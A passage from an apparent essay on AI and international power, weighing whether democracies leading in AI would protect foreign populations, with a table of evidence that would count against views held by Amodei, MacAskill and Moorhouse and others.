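A more serious difficulty is that democracies were no gentler than other states in colonial wars. They were more willing to give up colonies without a war, which supports Amodei up to a point. Foreigners would probably have a better chance under a power with a free press and independent courts than under the Chinese Communist Party, but that would depend on these institutions surviving AI and on voters caring about people abroad.

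MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a race for the lead is risky too, because a country about to fall hopelessly behind might attack while it still could. They suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, so that no single country can dominate. Weaker states could then also bargain with more than one patron, as Kyrgyzstan did when the United States and Russia both wanted its favour. Amodei cautions that under a balance of power, each power could still repress its own people.

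### Evidence that would count against each view

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Foreign powers treat people worse once they stop needing them | Countries that lose their exports to AI keep their aid, market access and borders for many years |
| Wealth will make the leaders generous | The leaders' incomes rise rapidly while aid and market access shrink |
| Norms will protect weak states | A leading power annexes territory and other governments soon go back to normal relations with it |
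| Cheap AI will protect weak states | The gap between the best closed and open models widens, or leaders cut off chips at will |
| AI systems will refuse abusive orders | Armies obtain capable versions without the refusals |
| A lead by democracies protects foreigners | Democracies use AI abroad in ways they ban at home, and their voters and courts accept it |
| It makes no difference to foreigners whether democracies lead | Democracies accept enforceable limits on their use of AI abroad that autocracies reject |

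Much of this evidence could arrive too late. A power that still needs other countries' minerals or chip machines has selfish reasons to treat them well, so its good conduct now is weak evidence of what it would do if it stopped needing them. The better tests are relationships in which the need has already gone. If AI takes over most of the office work that rich countries buy from the Philippines, for example, the terms they then offer Filipinos on trade, visas and aid will be better evidence than anything they promise now. That test would still be imperfect, because the United States also wants to use Philippine military bases.
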